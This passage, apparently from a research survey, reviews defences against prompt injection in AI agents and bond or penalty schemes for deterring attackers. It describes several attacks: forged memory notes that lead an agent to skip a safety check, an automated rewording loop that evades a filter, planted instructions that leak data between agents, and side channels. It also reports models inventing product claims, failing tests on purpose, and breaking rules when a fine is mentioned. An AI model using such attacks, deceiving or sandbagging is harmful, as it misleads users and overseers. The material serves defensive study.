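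They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. The test covered the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, combined with every attacker goal in that setting. The figures are shares of these cases, averaged over three runs:

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
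| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, but this is weak evidence that Progent can withstand adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so we can't tell how much of the 2.6% is due to Progent and how much to a weak attack. They also used a single handwritten template, whereas the search attack that broke the filters used up to 800 queries per case. The result does agree with AutoDojo, where repeated rewriting also failed to raise the success rate against Progent.

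A stronger test would look for attacks that use only calls the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues leave this for later work.

In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks solved under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss with GPT-4o, so the small model probably wrote poor rules.

### A wording filter and a record check

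*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compares the two approaches more directly. It studies agents that keep notes between steps, such as an agent that must validate a source before adding it to a medical record. An attacker who can write to the notes, perhaps through a compromised plug-in, adds a note implying that the agent has already validated the source. The note contains no instruction, but the agent reads it and skips the check.

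The first defence is a filter called SENTINEL, which discards notes with suspicious features such as certain phrases or claims about hundreds of earlier runs. Rahman and Kim rebuilt it from its published description. The second is their own system, PoEM, which ignores the wording of the notes. When the agent performs a safety check, trusted software adds an entry to a separate record. The agent may skip a check only if this record shows it has already performed that check on the same item.

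To prevent forgery, each entry ends with a code that the software computes using a secret key $k$:

$$m_i=\mathrm{HMAC}_k(a_i\,\|\,x_i\,\|\,s_i\,\|\,m_{i-1})$$

Here $a_i$ is the action, $x_i$ the item, $s_i$ the step number and $m_{i-1}$ the code of the previous entry. HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key, so a false entry breaks the chain, and the agent then performs the check.

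SENTINEL stopped all of the original forged notes, but reworded notes got past it. Against GPT-4o, the reworded notes succeeded in 300 of 300 attempts with the filter and 295 of 300 with no defence. Against the small model Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded in 133 of 300 attempts either way. Rahman and Kim think the stronger model was easier to fool because it was better at understanding hints. With PoEM, none of these attempts succeeded on any of the three models tested.

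They then automated the attack by giving a language model SENTINEL's list of suspicious features. The model wrote notes in batches of eight and learned after each batch which notes the filter had caught and which had failed to convince the agent. Against every model, it found a note that worked in its first batch. The filter didn't reduce the share of notes that succeeded, while PoEM stopped all of them.

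That attacker had practised only against the filter. Rahman and Kim tried three other attacks on PoEM itself: forging an entry without the key, relying on a real entry for a different item, and claiming that the item was exempt from the check. All three failed. PoEM also blocked no legitimate skips, whereas SENTINEL blocked a third of them in the main tests because some honest notes use the same words as forged ones.

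An agent that ignored its notes and always repeated the check would be just as safe as one with PoEM. The record lets the agent skip checks it has already done, and adds about 1.5 milliseconds per decision with 1,000 entries. It protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it, and an old entry stays valid even if the item has since changed, unless entries expire. The method works because trusted software can observe whether a check took place, but no such record could show whether a stranger's invoice is honest.

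### When the labels are wrong

CaMeL's protection depends on labelling data correctly. It treats everything in the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in a paragraph from a malicious web page, the planner treats it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction. The coordinator's program puts the summary into a written request to a messaging agent. That agent's planner treats the request as coming from its user, so it reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the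 applicants' data to an outsider. The system leaked the data even though CaMeL worked as designed in each of the three agents.

Their solution is to send instructions and data separately, so no value from a tool can enter the text the next planner reads. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 fixed attack cases per model. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with no defence, in 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and in none with the new arrangement. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even with no defence, so for the strongest models this test mainly measures CaMeL's downsides.

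### Leaks through the plan itself

Even correct labels don't capture everything that untrusted text can influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of how information moves through agents, identifies a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to true, then changes it to false if the quarantined model finds no deadline in an email. If the model finds one, the program skips the change, and "urgent" keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the email. A later check that relies on the label would then let the email influence an action it shouldn't affect.

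A related problem arises when the program contains a choice. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, the user asks the agent to book a hike if tomorrow is dry and buy two cinema tickets otherwise. An attacker who controls the forecast can decide which one the agent does. This doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text can't add new steps, because the planner wrote both options. But the attacker's control might matter a great deal if the choice were between paying an invoice and disputing it.

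Attackers may also be able to learn private information by watching what the agent does, through what security researchers call a side channel. If a program visits one web page when a confidential email contains a certain word and a different page when it doesn't, the owner of those pages learns whether the word is there. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two working side channels in their own system, CaMeL. In one, the attacker causes an error and learns private information from whether the program stops.

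### False content within permitted actions

Planted text can also do harm without changing which actions the agent takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, and the agent looks up the price online. An attacker who edits the page can make the agent pay Joe far too much. Xiang and colleagues use this example to criticise the payment policy that CaMeL used on AgentDojo, which requires the recipient to come from the user but doesn't limit where the amount comes from. The policy would also block payment of a legitimate bill if the recipient's details came from the invoice.

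One defense is to limit the form in which information reaches the model that acts. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined model pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews.

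They tried this on three kinds of agent. The attack success rate is a share of test cases, and the attacks were fixed in advance:

| Agent | Tasks solved, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The restriction did not reduce the agent's success on tasks where a few numbers or time slots gave it all the information it needed. In the bug-fixing test, it reduced the number of successful repairs by a third, because a bug report explains the problem in sentences and the agent received only a category and a list of suspicious places in the code.

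Because a number can't contain an instruction, a dishonest reviewer can no longer order the agent to leave the page. The reviewer can still submit a falsely high score for a bad product, although moving the median would take many fake reviews. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from the attacks they try to prevent. CaMeL and Progent don't cover it either when the agent's only output is text, such as a misleading summary.

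### How often the agent has to ask

When a rule blocks something useful, the usual remedy is to ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have measured the effect of restrictions unfairly. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents, but in those tests the restricted agent never asks for help. A careful company wouldn't let an undefended agent act alone either. GitHub's Copilot assistant, for example, requires approval for every tool call that does more than read.

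Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted approvals. They compared an agent that asks before every consequential call with three that use labels to decide when to ask. One simply adds labels and policies to the first agent, the second is FIDES, and the third is their own system, Prudentia, which tells the planner what the policies are so that it can avoid breaking them. All four had the same model, o3-mini, and ran AgentDojo's tasks with no attacks:

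| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies added | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The labels save work for a company that would otherwise approve every consequential call. But someone who now lets an undefended agent run unattended would see new task failures or new questions to answer.

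Prudentia saves some approvals by asking the user to vouch for a document rather than for each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. This also gives an attacker a better target, since an eleventh item hidden in the list would become trusted along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would notice and stop harmful actions. They acknowledge that frequent requests can lead people to approve without looking, and leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

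### Decisions that fixed rules can't make

Xiang and colleagues argue that even a well-designed gate will sometimes need a model's judgement. When the billing service's address changes, for example, a useful agent has to change its plan, and its permissions have to change too. A fixed rule can check whether the new address belongs to an approved company, but not whether it is the right replacement or whether it quietly adds a new source of data. Those judgements depend on what the user wanted, and so far only people and language models can make them.

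A model that reads the attacker's text in order to judge it can fall for the injection. Citing an earlier version of the Progent paper, Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for showing raw tool results to the model that updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The current version's check on expansions addresses the injection problem well if a careful person handles the approvals, but not if the software approves everything. If the software refuses everything, the agent can't work through Alice's to-do list.

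Xiang and colleagues propose restricting the input to the model that judges changes to the agent's plan. The software would keep a structured record of the steps so far, the source of each instruction and the proposed change. The judging model would receive only this record, never the web page or email behind it, and would answer only whether the change serves the user's request. Xiang and colleagues also suggest asking a model, before it opens a page, whether such a page should contain instructions. Instructions are expected in an installation guide, for example, but the software could reject any it found in a restaurant review.

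A third suggestion is to have a model write a small checking program before the text arrives. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the correct table cell and ignore every paragraph. An attacker could still put a false number in the cell, but couldn't use the page to give the agent orders.

Xiang and colleagues report no experiments on these proposals. The licence scam that Zscaler found would be a hard case. A model would expect to find instructions in software documentation, and the small payment might look reasonable in a structured record. The judge would also miss a useful warning sign, that the page hid the request from human readers, unless the record's designer had thought to include it.

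Some requests are too vague for even a perfect model to interpret on its own. If a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. A programmer who asks an agent to investigate a bug report may or may not want it to run a stranger's commands for reproducing the bug. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user to clarify such requests at the start of a task, and learn the user's preferences over time so that it interrupts less often. They accept that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete guarantee of security, and aim to block easy attacks and ensure that any successful attack takes a lot of effort.

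## The conditions under which an attack pays less than honesty

An action gate limits what an attacker can gain. Mechanism design in the strict sense can also make the attacker lose something, usually a bond. Suppose a marketplace requires sellers to post a cash bond before messaging customers' shopping agents. A judge, which may be a person, a model or an automatic test, decides whether a message contained an injection. If it did, the seller forfeits the bond.

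### How large the bond must be

Let $h$ be what an honest message earns the seller. An injection costs $c$ to write and gains $g$ with probability $s$. An attacker forfeits the bond $B$ with probability $q$, and an honest seller loses it by mistake with probability $f$. The expected payoffs are $h-fB$ for honesty and $sg-c-qB$ for an attack. Honesty pays at least as well if

$$h-fB\;\ge\;sg-c-qB$$

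If attackers lose the bond more often than honest sellers do, so that $q>f$, this rearranges to

$$B\;\ge\;\frac{sg-c-h}{q-f}$$

Honest sellers can also leave the marketplace, and they will if $h-fB$ is negative. They stay only if

$$B\;\le\;\frac{h}{f}$$

Suppose an honest message earns \$5, and an injection costs \$1 and has a 30% chance of gaining \$1,000. The bond must then satisfy these limits:

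| Attackers who forfeit, $q$ | Honest sellers who forfeit, $f$ | Smallest bond that makes honesty pay better | Largest bond honest sellers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | \$600 | \$500 |
| 50% | 0.1% | \$589 | \$5,000 |
| 5% | 0.1% | \$6,000 | \$5,000 |

If the judge's error rate is 1%, no bond works, because honest sellers leave before the bond is large enough to deter attacks. At an error rate of 0.1%, a wide range of bond sizes works. But if attackers then learn to word their messages so that the judge catches only 5% of them, no bond size works.

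A workable bond exists only if the lower limit is no higher than the upper one, which simplifies to

$$\frac{q}{f}\;\ge\;\frac{sg-c}{h}$$

In this example the right side is 59.8, so the judge must catch attackers about 60 times as often as it punishes honest sellers. Protect AI's classifier would fall far short as the judge, since its ratio was about 11 in the developer's own static test. Prompt Guard 2 had a ratio of 97.5 in Meta's static test, which would be enough until attackers adapted to it. The mechanism therefore depends on accurate detection, as a filter does.

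A judge has one advantage over a filter because it can wait to see what happened. It can check whether money went to the wrong account, and an attacker can't hide that by rewording the message.

If each bond stays in place until its owner forfeits it, the limits on its size are the amounts that an attacker and an honest seller earn before losing it. An honest seller sends $1/f$ messages on average before losing the bond by mistake, and so earns $h/f$, the upper limit. An attacker sends $1/q$ messages on average and earns $(sg-c)/q$, the lower limit, which is \$598 if the judge catches half of the attacker's messages. This is slightly above the \$589 in the table because an attacker with no honest business compares attacking with doing nothing, not with an honest sale.

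These limits, unlike the precision of a filter's alarms, don't depend on how rare attacks are. But a bond that satisfies the limits may still cost honest senders more than the attacks would have stolen. If the bond deters every attacker, everyone who forfeits one is innocent. With a 0.1% error rate, a million honest messages would lead to 1,000 wrongful forfeits, or \$600,000 in \$600 bonds. If only 100 injections would have arrived without the bond, they would have stolen about \$30,000.

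### Becker's theory and the cost of wrongful penalties

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, explains crime in much the same way. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the time and money on something else. If $Y$ is the income from the offence, $p$ the probability of conviction and $F$ the punishment in money terms, the expected utility is

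$$p\,U(Y-F)+(1-p)\,U(Y)$$

For someone who cares only about average income, this becomes $Y-pF$. Doubling the fine deters such a person as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Since catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker shows that the cheapest policy for such offenders combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine.

A larger bond can replace frequent checks, but it may not make up for a judge that attackers have learned to fool. If the marketplace saves money by examining only a tenth of its messages, $q$ falls from 50% to 5% and $f$ falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The smallest effective bond rises to about \$5,900, but honest sellers will accept one of up to \$50,000. If $q$ instead falls to 5% because attackers fool the judge, $f$ stays at 0.1% and no bond works.

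Later economists added wrongful punishment to Becker's model. Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey, *Law, Public Enforcement of*, shows that missing offenders and punishing innocent people both weaken deterrence. In the bond formula, a one-percentage-point rise in $f$ has the same effect on the smallest bond as a one-percentage-point fall in $q$. Starting from $q=50\%$ and $f=0.1\%$, either change raises the smallest bond from \$589 to \$601. But the rise in $f$ also cuts the largest bond honest sellers accept from \$5,000 to \$455. Polinsky and Shavell likewise note that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities.

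Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested how wrongful punishments and missed thefts affect deterrence in experiments where participants could steal from each other. Wrongful punishments weakened deterrence more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so ordinary risk aversion can explain it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of reputation penalties, also uses $q-f$ as the denominator in a formula for how much a calculating merchant can lie.

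### An unprofitable attack can still succeed

With a \$600 bond and a judge that catches half of attacks, an attacker loses \$1 on average. If success and detection are independent, the possible results are:

| Result of the attack | Probability | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Works, judge misses it | 15% | \$999 |
| Works, judge catches it | 15% | \$399 |
| Fails, judge misses it | 35% | −\$1 |
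| Fails, judge catches it | 35% | −\$601 |

The attacker has a 30% chance of making a profit, so someone who likes to gamble may still try. Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people respond to perceived penalties, which may differ from the real ones. An attacker who wrongly thinks the judge catches only 5% of injections expects to gain \$269.

For honesty to dominate the attack, it must do at least as well even when the injection works and the judge misses it, which requires

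$$g-c\;\le\;h$$

The attacker's gain could then be at most \$6. The size of the bond doesn't affect this limit, because an uncaught attacker gets the bond back. Any bond that honest sellers can lose by mistake makes dominance harder to achieve, since the judge might punish an honest seller in a case where it would have missed an attack.

A list of permitted payees can make attacking a dominated strategy, and the developer does not have to estimate $s$, $q$ or $f$ or guess what attackers believe. A bond can only make an attack unprofitable on average, provided those estimates are right.

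### Attackers who can't or won't pay

The marketplace can penalise attackers without identifying them because it already holds the bond they had to deposit before reaching an agent. Nobody has to deposit money to publish a web page, so a bond would not have stopped the licence scam that Zscaler found. To fine that attacker, someone would have to identify them and collect the money. Suppose investigators notice half of all attacks but collect from only one in fifty of those attackers. Then $q$ is 1%, and with $f$ at 0.1% the penalty would have to be about \$32,700.

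A fine also has little effect on an attacker with no money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls people judgment-proof when they can't afford to compensate their victims. Requiring a \$600 bond keeps out attackers who can't pay, but also honest sellers who can't spare the money. Sellers who can spare it still lose the use of it. At 5% annual interest, locking up \$600 for a month costs them \$2.50, half of what an honest message earns.

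Compulsory insurance might help, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, because insurers charge riskier customers more, which makes them pay for expected losses in advance. If premiums matched risk, insuring a \$600 bond would cost an honest seller, whose risk is 0.1%, about 60 cents and an attacker about \$300. But the insurer would have to tell the two apart before the attack, which is harder than judging a message afterwards.

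Some attackers don't want money. Suppose a spy values a company's secrets at \$50,000. With $q=50\%$ and $f=0.1\%$, the smallest effective bond would be about \$30,000, far more than honest sellers would accept, and a bond of any size might not deter a fanatic. Polinsky and Shavell discuss penalties that remove someone's ability to do harm, such as revoking a driving licence. Closing an attacker's account works this way until the attacker opens another. A gate removes the ability before the first attack, whatever the attacker's motive.

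### Penalties for agents, operators and platforms

A rule could instead penalise the agent that carried out the attack. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that a penalty will deter a competent AI agent if it falls on that agent and impedes its goal. This argument fits a hijacked agent poorly, because the agent may mistake the injected instruction for part of the user's task and so never weigh cheating against honesty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents do not value money or freedom by default. Developers could build agents that value their own money, but those agents might then put it ahead of their users' interests.

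Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that mentioning a fine that is unlikely to be imposed can make language models break a rule more often, whereas in Becker's theory adding a fine can only make an offence less attractive. They told 12 models, acting as purchasing assistants, that the law required certified suppliers, which cost at least \$2,400 more than an uncertified one. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was \$2,400, it complied 34% of the time. Compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that stating a fine turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits, an effect that an earlier study found in parents who collected their children late from daycare.

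Other tests of penalties on agents were also discouraging. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the chance to punish others, which makes people cooperate more, had no such effect on models of any size tested. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the main offender in a simulated town.

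The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, is a more promising target because it chooses the defences. An operator that would lose its own money to an injection already has a reason to protect its agent. It has less reason when the agent might leak a customer's data or send fraudulent mail to strangers. Suppose injections cost outsiders an average of 20 cents per task, and a gate that prevents 90% of this harm costs the operator 5 cents per task. The gate is worth having because it prevents 18 cents of harm. But an operator that has to pay for less than about 28% of the harm saves money by leaving the gate out.

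An AI agent with no assets is like an employee who can't pay a fine, so Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of employers and employees suggests where to put the penalty. If the employee can't pay, the fine should fall on the employer, because otherwise the two together escape part of it. An employer whose expected fine equals the harm has the right incentive to supervise, so if courts hold the employer responsible only half the time, the fine must be twice the harm.

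For cases where nobody can find the operator, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. The idea comes from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that capped an owner's liability. Like the seller's bond, this requirement works only where someone can refuse to deal with agents that don't meet it.

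If the platform that holds the bonds keeps the forfeited money, it profits from false accusations, which raise $f$. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar problem in law enforcement, where rewards make bribes less tempting to enforcers but give them a reason to frame innocent people. This can happen among agents too. In one test by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a dishonest host upheld all 55 of its own false reports. Paying forfeited bonds to victims would remove the platform's motive but give supposed victims a reason to lie.

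### Are permission layers mechanism design?

*Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, argues that agent developers already practise mechanism design. In late March, the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code became public by accident. The post cites, with caution, an estimate that less than 2% of this code calls the model and decides what to do. Much of the rest restricts the agent by refusing actions that change anything unless a rule permits them, keeping parallel agents from interfering with each other, and holding privileged actions for approval.

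The post compares these restrictions with the rules of a blockchain, which try to make dishonesty unprofitable instead of relying on participants to be honest. Similarly, the permission layer limits an agent's actions until bad outcomes are no longer profitable. The post also raises the question of whether this comparison is useful or a category error.

Whether restrictions make an attack less profitable than honesty depends on whose incentives they change. A list of permitted payees changes an outside attacker's incentives, but not those of a hijacked agent, which earns nothing whether or not the payment goes through. The list only blocks the agent's tool call.

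Another concern in the post is that one system enforces an agent's permissions while a different one carries out its actions. The operator's computer may check the permissions while the payment takes place on a blockchain. If the operator's software fails, the blockchain will carry out a payment that the permissions should have stopped. An open question in the post is whether the permissions could be recorded on the blockchain, so that the same system checks them and makes the payment.

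Another of the author's doubts matters more for bonds. Standard theory assumes that participants choose their best response, but agents sometimes do the wrong thing with full confidence. The author therefore asks whether the analysis should include a chance of error. In the marketplace example, suppose honest sellers use agents to write their messages, and a share $e$ of these messages contain an injection because the agent malfunctioned or someone hijacked it. The judge can't tell these messages from deliberate attacks, so an honest seller's chance of losing the bond rises from $f$ to

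$$(1-e)f+eq$$

With $q=50\%$, $f=0.1\%$ and no income from the faulty messages, an error rate of 1% lowers the largest bond that honest sellers accept from \$5,000 to about \$826. The smallest effective bond is about \$595, so only bonds between about \$595 and \$826 work. At an error rate of 2%, honest sellers accept at most \$446, and no bond works. A gate on the agent's messages has no such limit, because it blocks a forbidden action without charging anyone for the mistake.

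### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

The bond formula assumes that the designer knows what an attacker wants and can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory for AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. The agent first reports something about itself, such as its score on a safety test. The designer then recommends an action and attaches rewards to the agent's possible actions. Finally, the agent learns more about the situation and acts.

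Because the agent acts after reporting, the rules must give it reasons both to be honest and to obey. Let $t$ be the agent's true type (its preferences, abilities and information) and $\hat t$ any type it could imitate. Let $a_t$ be the recommended action, $d$ any other way the agent could act, and $\theta$ the state of the world. With $u_t$ for the agent's own payoff and $r$ for the reward, the rules are incentive compatible if

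$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(a_t,\theta)+r(t,a_t,\theta)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(d,\theta)+r(\hat t,d,\theta)\big]$$

for every such $\hat t$ and $d$. This rules out a combined deception, in which an agent pretends to be weak during testing and then uses its hidden abilities once it has permission to act.

An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't pass a test that is beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues show why this matters when choosing a limit on what an agent may do, such as a spending cap. In their example, the right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent can go no higher than $c$ and prefers an action $b$ higher than the right one. If the designer knew $b$ and $c$, the best cap would be the smaller of $c$ and $1-b$.

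Suppose a weaker agent has $c=0.7$ and $b=0.1$, while a stronger one has $c=0.9$ and $b=0.4$. The best caps would be 0.7 for the weaker agent and 0.6 for the stronger one, so the stronger agent would gain by failing the test. If their biases were swapped, the best caps would be 0.6 for the weaker agent and 0.9 for the stronger one. The stronger agent would then have no reason to fail, and the weaker one couldn't pass. In the general version of the example, the designer does as well with testing as with full knowledge if bias falls as ability rises, but no better than with one cap for everyone if bias rises with ability.

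The theory treats a prohibition as a reward of minus infinity, so permissions and penalties are both ways of setting rewards. This gives the ethresear.ch comparison some formal support. However, a real bond is finite, and honest people can refuse to post it. Bergemann and colleagues' conditions don't include the agent's choice to take part, so they have no equivalent of the upper limit $h/f$.

This difference matters most when Bergemann and colleagues use agents to check each other. Each agent's report earns a score that depends on how well it predicts the other agents' reports. In an example with two agents, honesty raises an agent's expected score by 2/9 of a point. If an agent could gain \$300 by lying, a point would have to be worth at least \$1,350 for honesty to pay. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards can be as large as necessary at no cost, which may be reasonable for reward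 signals in training but not for money in a marketplace.

They also study a weaker AI that monitors a stronger one and may have a bias of its own. Their formulas give the following losses to the human if the monitor's bias is 0.1, where a loss is the average squared distance from the right action:

| What the monitor may do | Loss if the stronger agent has no bias | Loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
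| Approve or refuse | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A more powerful monitor corrects a badly biased agent better, but it also imposes its own bias on an agent that needed no correction. A model that writes rules for an action gate, as in Progent, poses a similar tradeoff. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this tradeoff in their example by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. If the monitor misreports the stronger agent's bias, the schedule it picks sometimes leads that agent to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes even more.

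None of this models prompt injection, because the agent's preferences are assumed to be unknown but fixed, with no outsider trying to change them. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, so their results hold for a given prompt. An injection changes the prompt after the agent has made its report, and the rewards may no longer suit the agent's preferences. A prohibition that software enforces would still work, because it doesn't depend on those preferences.

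*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose aims and abilities change over time, and lets their later permissions depend on earlier behaviour. This setting better matches an agent that reads new text at every step. But an agent that has behaved well can still encounter an injection later, and an attacker can wait until the agent's permissions are broad enough to be worth exploiting.

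Actions the designer doesn't know about also remain a problem for the theory. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses the economic result that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of what the work produces. The result assumes that no action available to the worker, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. AISI lists designing rules without that assumption as an open problem. Such rules would have to weigh the chance of harm against the usefulness lost by restricting the agent.

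## Bonds, reputation and payment rules tried with LLM agents

None of the studies below tests a bond or a penalty against prompt injection. Three examine false claims about products in markets where language models are the sellers. Another concerns agents that avoid paying for a service, and a field study looks for fake reviews in a public registry of agents. An auction experiment tests whether models find their best strategy, and a theoretical paper covers payments that a language model decides.

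These studies are still relevant to the bond formula, which assumes that sellers compare what honesty and cheating would earn them. When a seller's agent writes the messages, a penalty deters cheating only if the agent or its owner responds to it.

### Selling when lies cost nothing

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers that faced no penalty. The researchers assigned a seller agent to each of ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and let it rewrite the tool's description every round. Each seller's only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. Buyer agents then chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which choices would have produced an answer.

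All five production models tried as sellers came to write tool descriptions promising data that the tools mostly failed to return. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final descriptions each contained an average of 4.7 claims on Amazon, and 3.3 on Instagram, that contradicted the sample output the seller had seen. The other four models averaged at most 0.8. Gemini's sellers also copied each other until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and began choosing by position in the list. On Amazon, the share of questions answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% that random choice would give.

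### A reputation penalty based on complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026) models a platform that can't check whether a product claim is true. The platform sees only complaints, and satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The model is a leader-follower game in which the platform commits to a penalty rule and the merchants then write their listings.

Let $r$ be a seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and $D$ the rate of complaints. Each round, the seller's reputation falls by

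$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\;D-\tau)$$

where $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Reputation also recovers slowly by itself, and a lower reputation means fewer sales. The platform sets the tolerance $\tau$ a little above the rate of mistaken complaints, so honest sellers lose nothing. The penalty grows with reputation because buyers look less critically at a trusted seller's claims, and the same lie therefore draws fewer complaints.

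In the experiments, $\tau$ was about 7.5% and $\lambda$ about 3.6. A 17.5% complaint rate would cost a seller with the highest reputation $0.46c$ and a seller with almost no reputation about $0.10c$.

The researchers simulated markets of 30 merchants with real product catalogues and four older models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty, 96% under three established reputation rules, and 89% when the researchers removed the tolerance.

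The penalty did much less to stop the lying. In a preliminary test, merchants under competitive pressure invented 63 to 80% of the attributes they added, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The penalty alone barely changed this rate, which fell only when the software also put a note in the merchant's prompt after its reputation dropped. The note warned the merchant that a recent change to the listing had reduced its reputation and sales, and told it not to repeat the change. Together, the penalty and the note cut the rate by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

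The researchers conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they lied freely when there was no penalty for lying. As a control, the researchers gave other merchants a neutral note of similar length at the same moments, and it had no effect. But no merchant received the warning without first losing reputation, so the experiment can't show whether the merchants reacted to lost sales or simply obeyed the warning's instruction to undo the last change. An honest owner might add such a warning to an agent's prompt, but a fraudster would have no reason to.

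A seller can also lie within the tolerance. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied buyers complain, a seller who misleads 10% of buyers has a complaint rate of exactly 7.5% and pays no penalty. The closer the two complaint rates are, the more a seller can lie without penalty, and the rule fails completely when complaints don't distinguish liars from honest sellers.

When the researchers told models to exploit the tolerance, the models did it poorly. They invented 47 to 77% of the claims they added and lost their reputation as a result, but by then they had misled 24 to 35% of buyers, whereas perfectly calculated cheating would have misled about 2%. A penalty designed for rational cheats may therefore be less effective at containing clumsy ones.

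Prompt injection would make the complaints less reliable. Someone who buys a "waterproof" jacket finds out when it rains that it leaks, but a user may never find out that their agent sent an address book to a stranger.

### Warranties backed by a deposit

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a bond. Ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds in a simulated market with fixed prices. A high-quality product cost \$4 to make and sold for \$8, while a low-quality one cost \$2 and sold for \$3. A seller therefore made \$4 on an honest high-quality sale, \$1 on an honest low-quality sale, and \$6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality.

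One version of the market had only buyers' ratings. In the other, a seller could also attach a warranty to a listing by depositing \$8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer who suspected a lie could pay \$1 to challenge it, and received the deposit if the product was in fact low quality. If buyers challenge a share $p$ of false warranted listings, lying earns $6-8p$ on average, which is less than the honest \$4 once

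$$p>\tfrac14$$

The earlier bond formula gives the same threshold if the judge never punishes an honest seller. The judge could not make that mistake here, because the simulation stored the true quality of every product.

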